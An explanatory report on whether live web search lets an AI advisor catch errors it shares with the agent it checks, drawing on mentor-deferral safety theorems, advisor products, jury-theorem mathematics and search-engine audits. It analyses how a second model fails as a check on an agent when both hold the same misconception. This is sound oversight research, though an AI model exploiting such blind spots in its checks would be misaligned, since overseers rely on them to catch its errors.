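# Whether live web retrieval lets an AI advisor correct errors it shares with an AI agent

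## The agent, the advisor and the errors they share

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. The model reads a request, picks an action such as running a search or sending a message, looks at the result and picks the next action. An advisor is a second AI model that the agent can consult during the task, and whose guidance the agent follows or weighs. Developers add an advisor because a second opinion may catch a mistake before it does harm.

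A second opinion helps little, though, on questions where both models make the same mistake, and language models learn from much the same text. One proposed remedy is to let the advisor search the web while it answers, so that it can use evidence that neither model has stored. However, many of the mistakes originally came from the web.

### How two models come to hold the same false belief

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer feeds it a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. If a statement appears often, the model will tend to produce it later when a question calls for it. A model's stored belief is what it answers from training alone, with no documents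 in its input. Research papers usually call this "parametric knowledge". A misconception here is a false belief that public text repeats so often that models learn it as if it were true.

Models built by different companies do not share weights, but their training text overlaps heavily. Where the web is consistently wrong in one way, both models will tend to be wrong in that way too. The agent and advisor share an error when they give the same wrong answer to a question. Some shared errors would happen by chance, so researchers use the term error correlation for how much more often two models err together than their separate error rates would predict. Ideally, the errors would be independent, meaning that, given the true answer to a question, knowing that the agent erred would not help predict whether the advisor errs.

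Models share errors partly because they learn from overlapping web text. Some developers also train one model on the output of another, which passes on mistakes directly. Training after pretraining, in which developers reward good answers, can reduce shared errors by removing a misconception from one model but not another.

Suppose a user tells an AI agent that a flatmate has been missing since the morning and asks for help. The agent has wrongly learned that the police accept a missing-person report only after 24 hours. It lists friends to call, drafts a message to neighbours, and schedules the police report for the following day. It then consults an advisor that has learned the same false rule. The advisor improves the list of friends but leaves the schedule unchanged, so the two models agree on a plan that still delays the police report.

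The 24-hour rule is a myth; police forces generally take a missing-person report at once. Acting on the myth could do harm. *Internet of Things Enabled Policing Processes* (2019), a computing paper that uses missing-person cases as its motivating scenario, describes the first few hours after a disappearance as the most crucial, though it states this as background without testing it. The example is an illustration, not a finding about any particular model. A strong model of 2026 may well get this question right, since corrections of the myth are about as easy to find as the myth itself. The shared errors that survive in current models are probably more obscure, which helps them survive and also makes them poor examples.

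### What happens when a model searches the web

Live web retrieval means that, while answering, a model searches the current web rather than a stored copy, and the pages found are placed in its input. OpenAI's *web search* documentation describes both a live mode, which is the default, and a cached mode that searches saved web content. The distinction may matter little for an old myth, since a saved copy of the web would also contain the corrections, but it matters for facts that changed after the model's training ended.

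The process has several steps, and a misconception can get through at each of them.

1. The model decides whether to search at all. The developer must first have made the tool available: in OpenAI's system, leaving it out of the configuration turns search off, and a request in the prompt does not turn it on. Even with the tool at hand, a model that has a ready answer may give it without looking. The agent in the example is not in doubt about the 24 hours, so it has no obvious reason to check them.
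2. The model writes a query. "Is there a waiting period for missing-person reports" invites a correction. "What to do before the 24 hours are up" takes the myth for granted, and pages that match it may do the same.
3. A search engine returns a ranked list of results, usually with a title, an address and a short extract for each. Developers can narrow the list beforehand. OpenAI lets them restrict search to as many as 100 chosen websites and supply a location, which would matter here because police procedure differs between countries.
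4. The model picks some results, and the software fetches the text of those pages. Some systems skip this step and work from the extracts alone.
5. The software places the retrieved text in the model's input, next to the question and the earlier conversation. OpenAI offers low, medium and high settings for how much search information the model receives, with medium as the default.
6. The model answers, with its stored belief and the retrieved passages both bearing on what it writes.

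Correcting evidence is a passage that supports the true answer against the model's stored belief. In the example, this could be a police force's page stating that there is no waiting period. To correct its error, the model has to find this evidence and then give the answer it proposes, which is called adoption. The model can also adopt a false answer. If one is already in the conversation before the model searches or reads anything, it is called a wrong hint, and the model may adopt it and let it influence how it reads the evidence. An agent that writes "I will file the report tomorrow, once 24 hours have passed" and then asks for advice has unintentionally given its advisor a wrong hint.

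### A guarantee that depends on the mentor

Theoretical work on agents that ask for help partly explains why a shared error matters more than any other error. In this work the helper is a mentor, and safety results usually take the mentor's conduct as the standard.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes the clearest case. Its agent is an idealised learner that needs far too much computation to run in any complex setting, but it shows what deferring can and cannot achieve. The agent assigns a probability to each of a set of candidate models of the world. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 0.95. It then chooses the course of action with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models. Raising β makes the agent more cautious because it brings in more models,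 including some that predict lower rewards.

An agent like this would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, who "could be a human or a known-safe policy". At each step the agent samples one candidate model of the world and one of the mentor, in proportion to their probabilities, and estimates how well things would go if the mentor acted. It defers if that estimate beats its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. The mentor then chooses the action, which is a stronger role than giving advice.

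Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened before, subject to a technical limit on how hard E is to detect. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w), the agent never causes E for the first time, where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true model of the world and c is a constant that depends on E. The bound approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

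The proof relies on the fact that for every event E, there is a candidate model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, observations cannot distinguish this doomsday model from the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the doomsday model. Any action that brings about E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. Nobody has to describe E to the agent in advance, or even know that E is bad.

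The exception is in the theorem's wording, which rules out E "unless perhaps the mentor selects" the action. When Cohen and Hutter interpret the theorem as protection against catastrophe, they explicitly assume that one trusts the mentor not to cause one.

Let E be the event that a whole day passes without a report to the police, and suppose the mentor holds the 24-hour belief. The cautious agent defers to the mentor, who waits. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover the mentor's own choices. The mentor's error can also affect later cases. Once E has happened and some reward has followed, the observations rule out the doomsday model. The theorem applies only to the agent causing E for the first time, so in the next case the agent may wait a day without asking anyone.

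The mentor's performance is a lower limit for such an agent, which can learn to do better. Cohen and Hutter give a toy case in which the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time because the rewards reveal the mentor's mistake. Waiting a day to report a missing person rarely produces such a clear signal. Many missing people come home by themselves, so the delay will usually look harmless, and when it does cause harm, the agent learns of the mistake too late to help that person.

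Later work on asking for help keeps the same standard. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives the agent a payoff at each step equal to the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, and multiplies these payoffs to get the overall chance. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's performance and its own, and the aim is for this gap to shrink to zero while questions to the mentor become rare. The mentor need not be perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting a day in one case lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.99 to 0.90, and that the mentor would wait. If the agent also waits, its overall chance and the mentor's are both multiplied by 0.90, so the step adds nothing to the regret even though someone's risk has risen by nine percentage points.

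The model in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) rules out the way of correcting errors that the coin example left open. In this model, the agent never observes its payoffs, and its only feedback is what the mentor does when asked. The mentor's policy determines which actions count as correct. The agent therefore cannot discover that its mentor is wrong, so the correction has to come from outside the pair.

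Unlike these mentors, an AI advisor returns text, which the agent can ignore. This is a safeguard when the advisor is wrong and the agent is right, but not when they share an error, because the agent has no reason to reject advice that confirms what it already believes.

### Two advisor products of 2026

The AI company Anthropic sells an advisor of this kind. *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced the tool, which pairs a cheaper model, called the executor (the agent in this report), with a more capable advisor model. The advisor returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The tool is mainly meant to save money by using the expensive model only at difficult moments, and Anthropic reports better benchmark scores at lower cost for some pairings.

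Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation describes how the advisor gets its evidence. The agent decides when to call the advisor, but the call is empty and contains no question. Anthropic's server assembles the advisor's input from the whole transcript, which includes the developer's instructions, the earlier turns, the results of every tool the agent has used, and the text the agent has produced so far. The advisor runs without tools, so it can't gather more evidence. It writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or less), and the agent carries on with that advice in its input.

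So the Anthropic advisor can read only the web pages that the agent fetched with its own queries. If the agent searched for "what to do before the 24 hours are up", the advisor sees those results and cannot run a better search. It also sees the agent's plan to wait, which is a wrong hint. The advisor can tell the agent to look something up, and the agent can then consult it again with the new pages in the transcript, but this depends on the advisor already doubting the belief.

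The timing of consultations is another problem. Anthropic says that its coding product, Claude Code, tends to consult the advisor before it commits to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before it declares a task done. An agent with a misconception may show no sign of difficulty. One optional prompt that Anthropic suggests to developers has the agent answer simple factual lookups without consulting the advisor. In the example, the 24-hour belief would therefore reach the advisor only as a detail in a larger plan, if at all. Anthropic does not, however, present the tool as a fact-checker, and it describes single-turn question answering as a weaker fit.

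The rules for handling disagreement have a similar gap. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code generally follows the advice but adapts when its own evidence contradicts a specific claim, for example when a recommended step fails or a file does not match what the advisor wrote. This is sensible, but it applies only when there is a conflict, and two models with the same false belief do not produce one.

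Anthropic also requires the advisor to be one of its own models and at least as capable as the agent. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to models from many providers, by contrast lets any model in its catalogue advise any other, so an agent from one company can consult an advisor from another. It is uncertain whether this makes the advisor independent of the agent, since different companies train their models on much of the same web. If neither the developer nor the agent chooses an advisor model, OpenRouter defaults to the model already running, and the agent consults another copy of itself.

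OpenRouter's advisor ordinarily sees less than Anthropic's. It works from a prompt in which the agent describes what it wants help with, unless the developer sets an option to forward the full conversation. A short prompt can omit the agent's false belief, or it can contain little besides that belief ("draft a report to file once the 24 hours have passed"). When a later request replays the conversation, the advisor also receives its own earlier advice, including any mistake it endorsed.

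According to an earlier version of OpenRouter's documentation, *Advisor*, developers could give the advisor its own tools, including web search, and transcript forwarding was off by default. This setup is close to the remedy, in which a second model runs its own search without first reading the agent's reasoning. The current design is narrower, according to Rogers's post *Advisor*, which OpenRouter has since updated. The post describes the advisor as single-turn, with no tool loop of its own, and directs developers who want a second model with tools to a separate feature, the subagent.

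A subagent can have web search. According to OpenRouter, it sees only a task description from the agent, not the conversation, and has no memory between tasks. OpenRouter intends it for handing routine work to smaller and cheaper models, but a developer could use a strong model instead and ask it to check a plan. By the current descriptions, neither company's advisor searches the web itself, so a developer who wants one that does has to build it, from a subagent or from scratch. That developer would want to know beforehand whether the search is likely to help.

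### What the evidence has to show

Comparing the advisor's accuracy with and without search can mislead us about whether search corrects the errors it shares with the agent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. The advisor without search also gets 20 wrong, and on 10 of these it gives the same wrong answer as the agent. Search then halves the advisor's errors, raising its accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent.

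If the 10 errors that disappeared were the advisor's own, all 10 shared errors remain. The advisor still repeats the agent's mistake on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and it is no better at correcting the agent's errors. If the 10 shared errors disappeared instead, the accuracy figures are the same, but the advisor no longer repeats any of the agent's mistakes.

Search may do little to correct misconceptions that the agent and the advisor share. It should help most with facts that a model never stored, such as recent events and obscure details. It may help less with misconceptions, because the model already has a wrong answer and some web pages repeat it. In an average over all questions, a large gain on missing facts can hide a small gain, or none, on misconceptions.

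An advisor that gives a different wrong answer from the agent's can still help, since the disagreement may prompt the agent to check. An advisor that searches may also talk the agent out of a right answer, and any such losses count against the gains. Shared errors require a narrower measure than accuracy: how often the advisor gives the same wrong answer as the agent, among the questions the agent gets wrong. Comparing this rate with and without live web search shows whether search reduces shared errors.

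## Theory: when a search makes the second opinion independent

Two opinions are independent if, once we know the truth, knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. Before we know the truth, even independent opinions can be related. Two good models, for example, agree on most questions because both are usually right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, illustrate this with a jury. If one competent juror believes the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so a second competent juror is more likely to believe it too.

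If an agent and an advisor each get 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4 per cent of questions (0.2 × 0.2). The advisor therefore catches four out of five of the agent's mistakes.

### Why a common cause breaks independence

Errors like these are independent only if the truth is the only thing that influences both opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann add sunny weather to the jury example and suppose that it makes every juror more lenient. The weather is then a second common cause of the jurors' votes, alongside the truth. Even if we already know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's "innocent" vote is evidence of sunshine, which makes an "innocent" vote from another juror more likely.

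Overlapping training text can make two language models' answers dependent, even if the models never exchange a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are independent merely because the voters do not influence one another. A secret ballot stops that influence, but the voters still share evidence. Similarly, hiding the agent's reasoning from the advisor keeps it from swaying the advisor, but the two models still share training text.

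Dietrich and Spiekermann recover independence by holding constant both the truth and everything else that influences more than one opinion. The opinions are then usually independent, as long as neither affects the other (an advisor that reads the agent's plan fails this condition). But this kind of independence is less useful, because on some problems, which they call hard, the shared evidence is misleading and each person is more likely to be wrong than right. One of their examples is a team of doctors who all rely on a false negative pregnancy test.

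Their theorem for this setting assumes that each opinion is right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, where p is above one half. As the group grows, the share of problems its majority gets right approaches the share that are easy. With p = 0.8, a single model is right on 80 per cent of easy yes-or-no questions and 20 per cent of hard ones. A majority of three is right on about 90 per cent of the easy questions but only about 10 per cent of the hard ones. A popular misconception is a hard problem in this sense, so consulting more models with the same training makes the result worse. The argument for letting the advisor search is that it needs different evidence.

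Milder dependence does less damage. According to Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that large majorities still become reliable if the average correlation between votes stays below a limit, which tightens as the group grows. For two voters who are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, Kaniovski gives the correlation as

(P(both right) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

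The correlation between two votes is zero when the votes are independent. In larger groups, the correlations between pairs do not determine how reliable the majority is. Kaniovski proves one theorem in which positive correlation lowers the majority's reliability and another in which correlation has no effect. But with only one agent and one advisor answering yes-or-no questions, their two error rates and the correlation between their errors determine how often both are right, both are wrong, or only one is right.

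### What an agreeing advisor is worth

An agent usually reads its advisor's advice and becomes more or less confident, rather than holding a vote with it, so we need to know how much an agreeing second opinion should count. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a follower agree. The same is true when someone hears a rumour from four people who all heard it from one source.

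Goldman's argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In this report's notation, a is the chance that the advisor agrees with the agent when the agent is right, and J is the chance that the advisor gives the same wrong answer when the agent is wrong. Agreement multiplies the odds that the agent is right by a/J. If a equals J, the ratio is 1 and agreement adds nothing, even if the advisor sometimes disagrees. Goldman calls such a second expert a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first.

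If the agent is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. In an invented example, the advisor agrees with the agent 95 per cent of the time when the agent is right (a = 0.95) and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong (J = 0.6). The advisor's agreement then raises the odds to about 6.3 to 1, or 86 per cent. Halving J to 0.3 doubles those odds to about 12.7 to 1, or 93 per cent. On yes-or-no questions, full independence would require J = 0.05, because the advisor would then be wrong 5 per cent of the time whether the agent was right or wrong.

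Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle Goldman draws from such cases is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The objection matters less for an advisor model because it is seldom a pure follower. It shares only part of its training with the agent, so its agreement usually provides some evidence, and the ratio measures how much.

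Goldman also describes two ways a second expert can become at least partly independent of the first. The second expert may reach a belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or may test the first expert's reasons against objections the first never considered. An advisor that runs its own search tries the separate route. An advisor without tools, like Anthropic's, can only examine the agent's reasons, and it has little basis for testing them if it holds the same false belief.

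### The chance that the advisor repeats the error

How far search lowers J depends on what happens between the agent's question and the advisor's answer. Consider only questions on which the agent is wrong and asks for advice. Five probabilities describe the possibilities:

- c is the chance that the advisor would repeat the agent's error without search.
- s is the chance that the advisor searches.
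- r is the chance that a search brings correcting evidence into the advisor's input.
- u is the chance that the advisor adopts this evidence once it is there.
- h is the chance that a search leads the advisor into the agent's error when it would otherwise have avoided it.

In a fraction c of these cases the advisor is heading for the agent's error. It escapes only if it searches, the search delivers correcting evidence, and it adopts that evidence, which has a combined chance of s·r·u. It therefore still repeats the error in c(1 − s·r·u) of the cases. In the remaining fraction, 1 − c, it was going to avoid the error, but a search leads it there with a chance of s·h. Adding the two gives

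**J = c(1 − s·r·u) + (1 − c)·s·h.**

Without search, s is zero and J is simply c. Search lowers J only if it rescues the advisor more often than it misleads it, which means that

**c·r·u > (1 − c)·h.**

The chance of searching, s, no longer appears. It affects how much search helps or harms, but not whether it helps or harms. A developer who makes the advisor search every time will therefore magnify whichever effect search has, benefit or loss.

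The condition is also easier to meet when c is high, because there are more shared errors to remove and fewer correct answers to lose. An agent that consults another copy of itself may therefore gain more from search than one that consults a different model, although it does worse without search.

Two cases with invented inputs show how differently search can work out. In the first, both models are wrong about an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened. Few pages mention it, but most of those that do are right, and neither model has a strong stored belief that would resist correction. In the second, both models hold a popular misconception that many pages repeat and few correct.

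| | Obscure fact | Popular misconception |
|---|---|---|
| c, repeats the error without search | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| s, searches | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| r, correcting evidence arrives | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| u, adopts it | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| h, search leads it into the error | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| c·r·u against (1 − c)·h | 0.378 against 0.04 | 0.108 against 0.12 |
| J, repeats the error with search available | about 0.30 | about 0.61 |

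For the obscure fact, search halves the chance that the advisor repeats the error. For the misconception, search raises J slightly, and making the advisor search every time would leave J at about 0.61. If better sources raised r to 0.7 and lowered h to 0.1, J would drop to about 0.49 with the advisor still searching half the time, and to about 0.39 if it always searched. It makes sense to improve what the search returns before making the advisor search more.

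The formula probably overstates the benefit of search because it uses the same s whether or not the advisor holds the false belief. An advisor that holds the belief firmly may see less reason to search. If, in the misconception case, the advisor searches 30 per cent of the time when it shares the error and 70 per cent when it doesn't, J rises to about 0.65. This is because most of the searching happens when the advisor doesn't share the error, and in that case a search can only do harm.

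J also doesn't measure whether an advisor that avoids the agent's error is right, since the advisor may be wrong in some other way. None of the inputs has a universal value. We can estimate r from audits of search results, u and h from experiments with supplied passages, and s from tests with search on and off.

### Higher accuracy with more correlated errors

A search that raises the advisor's accuracy while barely changing J can even make the two models' errors more correlated. In another invented example, the agent gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. Without search, the advisor gets 24 wrong, including 12 that the agent also gets wrong. Search then corrects 10 of the advisor's 12 unshared errors but only 1 of the 12 shared ones.

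| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor's accuracy | 76% | 87% |
| Share of its errors that the agent also makes | 12 of 24 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Correlation between the two models | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| J, agent's errors that the advisor repeats | 12 of 20 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Agreements on a wrong answer | 12 of 80 (15%) | 11 of 89 (12%) |
| Disagreements in which the advisor is right | 8 of 20 (40%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

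The advisor is now a better model to ask in general, and its objections are far more trustworthy. But it objects to only one more of the agent's mistakes than before, and the two models' errors are more correlated. The correlation and J move in opposite directions here, so a study that reports only one of them could mislead.

A developer who knows the advisor's accuracy and assumes its errors are independent of the agent's would be badly overconfident when the two agree. Two independent models with accuracies of 80 and 87 per cent would be wrong in about 3.6 per cent of the cases in which they agree. In this example, they are wrong in 12 per cent of those cases.

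### Agents that never ask

J covers only the cases in which the agent asks, and an agent that is confident in a misconception may never ask. If the agent asks about only a fifth of its errors and J is 0.3, the advisor leaves 86 per cent of them unchallenged, because 80 per cent never reach it and it repeats another 6 per cent. If J were 0.61, the figure would be 92 per cent.

This account of how agents behave is inferred from how misconceptions work, not measured. If it is right, the questions agents bring to an advisor will include more obscure facts, which agents feel unsure about, and fewer popular misconceptions. A good J on those questions would then be weak evidence about the errors an agent never brings to the advisor. Consulting the advisor at fixed points, such as before the agent acts on a plan, would catch some of the errors the agent doesn't doubt, but only if the advisor checks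 the plan's factual assumptions as well as its steps.

### When both models read the same results

A search may also replace one common cause with another. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) consider a jury whose members all judge from the same evidence. The truth affects their votes only through that evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the jurors' readings are independent of each other.

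As more jurors join, the majority verdict converges on the ideal reading of the evidence, so its chance of being correct approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, extra jurors do not help. Dietrich and List contrast this limit with most earlier models of dependent votes, including Ladha's, in which moderate correlation slows the majority's approach to certainty but does not prevent it.

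The same structure appears when the advisor reads the pages the agent fetched, or types a similar query into the same search engine. Suppose the results are misleading on 15 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and each model independently follows the answer they support 90 per cent of the time. Each model is then wrong on 22 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 13 per cent, so J is 0.59. If each model had its own independent results of the same quality, J would be 0.22.

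The two models share a larger proportion of their errors when they follow the search results more closely. If both always follow the results, each one's accuracy rises from 78 to 85 per cent, but J rises to 1 because they are wrong on exactly the same questions. A more capable advisor that reads the agent's search results more faithfully is therefore more accurate but less useful as a check on the agent.

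An audit of ordinary queries will overestimate r for an advisor that repeats the agent's search after the agent has answered wrongly. In the example, the results are sound on 85 per cent of all questions but on only 39 per cent of those the agent gets wrong after reading them, because bad results often cause its errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that one person's error raises the probability that the common causes are misleading.

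Sharing results also has benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when people exchange sources before they vote, each ends up with a wider range of evidence, even though the group becomes less diverse. An agent that missed a good page benefits if the advisor passes it on. The advisor is more likely to find such a page if it writes its own query and searches in different places from the agent.

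Separate searches do not remove the ceiling entirely. Dietrich and List's result holds even if each juror sees only part of the evidence, as long as the evidence they use comes from the same pool. Two models that search the open web share such a pool. If the best reading of everything on the web supports the misconception, no choice of queries will make their errors independent, and correction would have to come from outside the web, such as from a phone call to the police.

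### Choosing evidence with a strong prior belief

An advisor with a firm stored belief may search in a way that favours it, and this need not be irrational. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge who must choose between two hypotheses and can first consult a source, such as a newspaper with a known slant. Each source gives one of two answers, and an angle measures how close the source lies to each hypothesis. The judge picks the source that minimises the expected probability of choosing wrongly.

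When the judge initially considers both hypotheses equally likely, the best source is neutral. As the judge's prior (the probability assigned before seeing the evidence) leans more towards one hypothesis, the best source becomes more biased towards that hypothesis. If the prior is strong enough, a neutral source is useless because neither of its answers would change the judge's choice.

Brody and colleagues work through an example in which the hypotheses lie 45 degrees apart. Suppose the judge gives the wrong hypothesis a prior of 90 per cent. Under their formulas, the neutral source contradicts the judge 69 per cent of the time, but the judge is still 80 per cent confident after a contradiction and doesn't switch. The slanted source, which the judge would choose as best, contradicts the belief only about 18 per cent of the time, but when it does, confidence falls to 8 per cent and the judge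 switches. The slanted source is therefore the better choice even for a mistaken judge who consults only one source, although it leaves the error in place more than four times out of five.

The judge's calculation relies on its own prior, which a misconception corrupts. Under that prior, the chosen source has only a 2 per cent chance of contradicting the belief, so another confirmation is unsurprising.

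This result deserves some caution because the analysis concerns human and animal judgement and uses the mathematics of quantum probability, in which two sources need not have a joint probability distribution. The part about strong priors follows from ordinary probability, but the shift towards slanted sources depends on this less common framework. Experiments would have to test whether language models choose their queries in a similar way.

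If they do, a strong false belief makes a search less likely to correct the error. The advisor has less reason to search, which lowers s. It writes queries that fit the belief, which lowers r, and it discounts a page that disagrees, which lowers u. Several pages can still overturn a belief that one page would not. In ordinary probability, three independent neutral sources that all contradict a 90 per cent belief are enough. If the three pages copied one another, they count as one, as in Goldman's case of the rumour.

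### An advisor that is wrong in a different way

Suppose the agent plans to wait 24 hours before reporting the missing flatmate, and the advisor replies that the police require 48 hours. Both are wrong, but their disagreement gives the agent a reason to check. J distinguishes this reply from agreement on 24 hours, whereas accuracy counts both as failures.

A disagreement multiplies the odds that the agent is wrong by (1 − J)/(1 − a), the counterpart to Goldman's ratio. If the agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time and a is 0.95, as before, a disagreement raises the chance that the agent is wrong to 67 per cent when J is 0.6, and to 78 per cent when J is 0.3. These figures include disagreements in which the advisor is also wrong. The philosophy article *Value of independence between experts* defends the related claim that groups of people with a greater range of critical viewpoints are less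 likely to accept a hypothesis in error.

The advisor's mistake helps the agent correct its own if the agent then looks up the rule with a neutral query or asks the user to call the police. If the agent adopts the advice, it will wait another day.

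## Audits: what web searches return and what chatbots repeat

Researchers audit search engines to find out how often a search turns up correcting evidence. They pick questions with known answers, send them to one or more engines and judge the pages that come back. This gives an estimate of r, the chance that correcting evidence reaches the advisor, and some idea of how much material could mislead it. Other researchers audit chatbots that search the web, and judge the answers instead of the pages.

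An audit can show what information is available online, but not whether it would correct a particular advisor's error. The auditor writes the queries in an audit, but an advisor would write its own, perhaps after reading the agent's mistake. A chatbot's answer also mixes what the model learned in training with what it found by searching. Auditors seldom check which questions the models would get wrong without search, even though shared errors can only occur on those questions.

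### Health questions on four search engines

Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, put 150 yes-or-no questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected the top 20 results for each. The questions come from a shared research task on health misinformation, whose organisers recorded the answers that current medical practice supports. The 50 questions from 2020 concern COVID-19, and the 50 each from 2021 and 2022 cover a wider range of topics. Software selected the passages that best matched each question, and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, judged whether they answered yes, no or not at all.

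Between 50 and 70 per cent of the results gave the right answer. Most of the others gave no answer. At any given rank, this was typically the case for 15 to 20 of the 50 questions in a set. Among the pages that did answer, 80 to 90 per cent were right. The results did not get noticeably worse further down the top 20, and no engine was significantly better than another.

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also simulated two kinds of reader. One accepts the first answer it finds, usually after one or two results. The other reads until it has three answers, which takes about five results, and goes with the majority. The extra reading didn't reduce the share of wrong decisions. They take this as a point in favour of the top result, but it also suggests that wrong pages cluster on the same questions. If 15 per cent of answers were wrong and the errors were scattered at random, a majority of three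 would be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. Reading several pages may therefore help an advisor less than expected, because the pages share errors too.

### Questions that every model missed

The same study includes a small test that comes close to the question of shared errors. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues gave the health questions to seven language models without search, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, and picked out the questions that all seven failed. For these questions, they then calculated the share of each search engine's top ten results that gave the right answer, and averaged it over the four search engines.

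| Question set | Right answers in the top ten, all questions | Right answers in the top ten, questions every model missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (COVID-19) | 53% | 6% |
| 2021 | 50% | 23% |
| 2022 | 60% | 4% |

A share of 6 per cent means an average of 0.6 correct results in a list of ten, so at most 60 per cent of the lists can have contained any. For the 2022 questions the limit is 40 per cent. The 2021 lists averaged more than two correct results each, so an advisor that read the whole first page would have had a better chance of finding one. Overall, though, an r taken from ordinary health questions would be far too high for the questions that the models get wrong together.

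Only one to three questions in each set (2 to 6 per cent) were missed by every model. Pages without an answer count as failures, so a low share of correct pages doesn't mean that the rest repeated the error. Some of the models' failures weren't misconceptions. When asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, models warned against swallowing it, but the expected answer was that disinfecting surfaces helps. The most common failure, though, was contradicting the medical consensus, as when GPT-4 suggested that evening primrose oil may help with eczema. Current models probably know more of these answers than the models of 2024 did.

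We should still expect a result in this direction, because if seven web-trained models all get a question wrong, the web is probably a poor source on it. Facts that changed after training are an exception.

### Data voids

A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so a search returns whatever other pages exist. Corrections of the 24-hour myth are easy to find, so it is not a data void. But a false detail about a minor official or a small clinic may have no correction, because someone would have to notice the error, investigate it and publish the result.

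Fact-checks seem to make chatbots considerably more likely to reject false claims. The preprint *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examines 2,268 responses by four leading models to 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected a fabrication 93 per cent of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, and 76 per cent of the time when none had. They repeated a fabrication outright in 3 per cent of responses and left the matter open in another 16 per cent. Part of the gap in rejection rates may arise because fact-checkers tend to pick prominent claims, which also attract ordinary news coverage.

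In the preprint's exploratory analysis, models repeated the particular vocabulary of corrections published before their training ended, which suggests that the fact-checks worked through training. If so, a fact-check often removes a model's false belief before any search. The errors left for search to correct will then tend to be ones that nobody has fact-checked, so a search will find little that corrects them.

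Searches on even prominent claims may return few fact-checks. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, examined search results for 20 narratives that recur in Russian state media. For each narrative, they wrote one neutral query and one in the narrative's own terms, had native speakers translate the queries into nine languages, and ran them on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo in January 2024. Trained coders judged 2,183 of the documents returned and found that 18 per cent supported the narrative. The share was 8 per cent in Hindi, 20 per cent in English and 36 per cent in Russian. Fact-checking sites supplied under 1 per cent of the documents.

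The coders put debunking pages in the same class as neutral and irrelevant ones, so the other 82 per cent cannot all be counted as correcting evidence. Several of the narratives also concern matters of judgement, such as whether Western media censor important information, and these are harder to fact-check. The study is therefore better evidence of what could mislead an advisor than of what could correct it.

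Tonneau and colleagues also tried a blocklist of known propaganda sites, but it caught only 35 per cent of the documents that supported the narrative. Around 20 per cent of the documents from news outlets and government sites supported it, compared with 3 per cent of those from Wikipedia and international organisations. An advisor limited to a short list of permitted sites might therefore be misled less often than one that searches the open web with a blocklist. However, the permitted sites are unlikely to cover the obscure facts on which search should help most.

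### Queries that take the claim for granted

The wording of a query can matter as much as its topic. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested two products that search the web and then write an answer: Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Of the 178 queries, 39 concerned 13 diagnoses that the medical literature treats as controversial, and 139 concerned the safety and complications of 28 medical procedures. For each diagnosis, one query gave only its name and two asked for its symptoms, which presupposes that the condition exists.

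When the query gave only the name, both products mentioned the dispute every time they answered. When it asked for symptoms, AI Overviews mentioned the dispute in 56 per cent of cases and Perplexity in 69 per cent. Wong and colleagues report that the summaries omitted the controversy even when the original sources discussed it. In those cases the search found correcting evidence but the model left it out of its answer, a failure that checking only the retrieved pages would miss.

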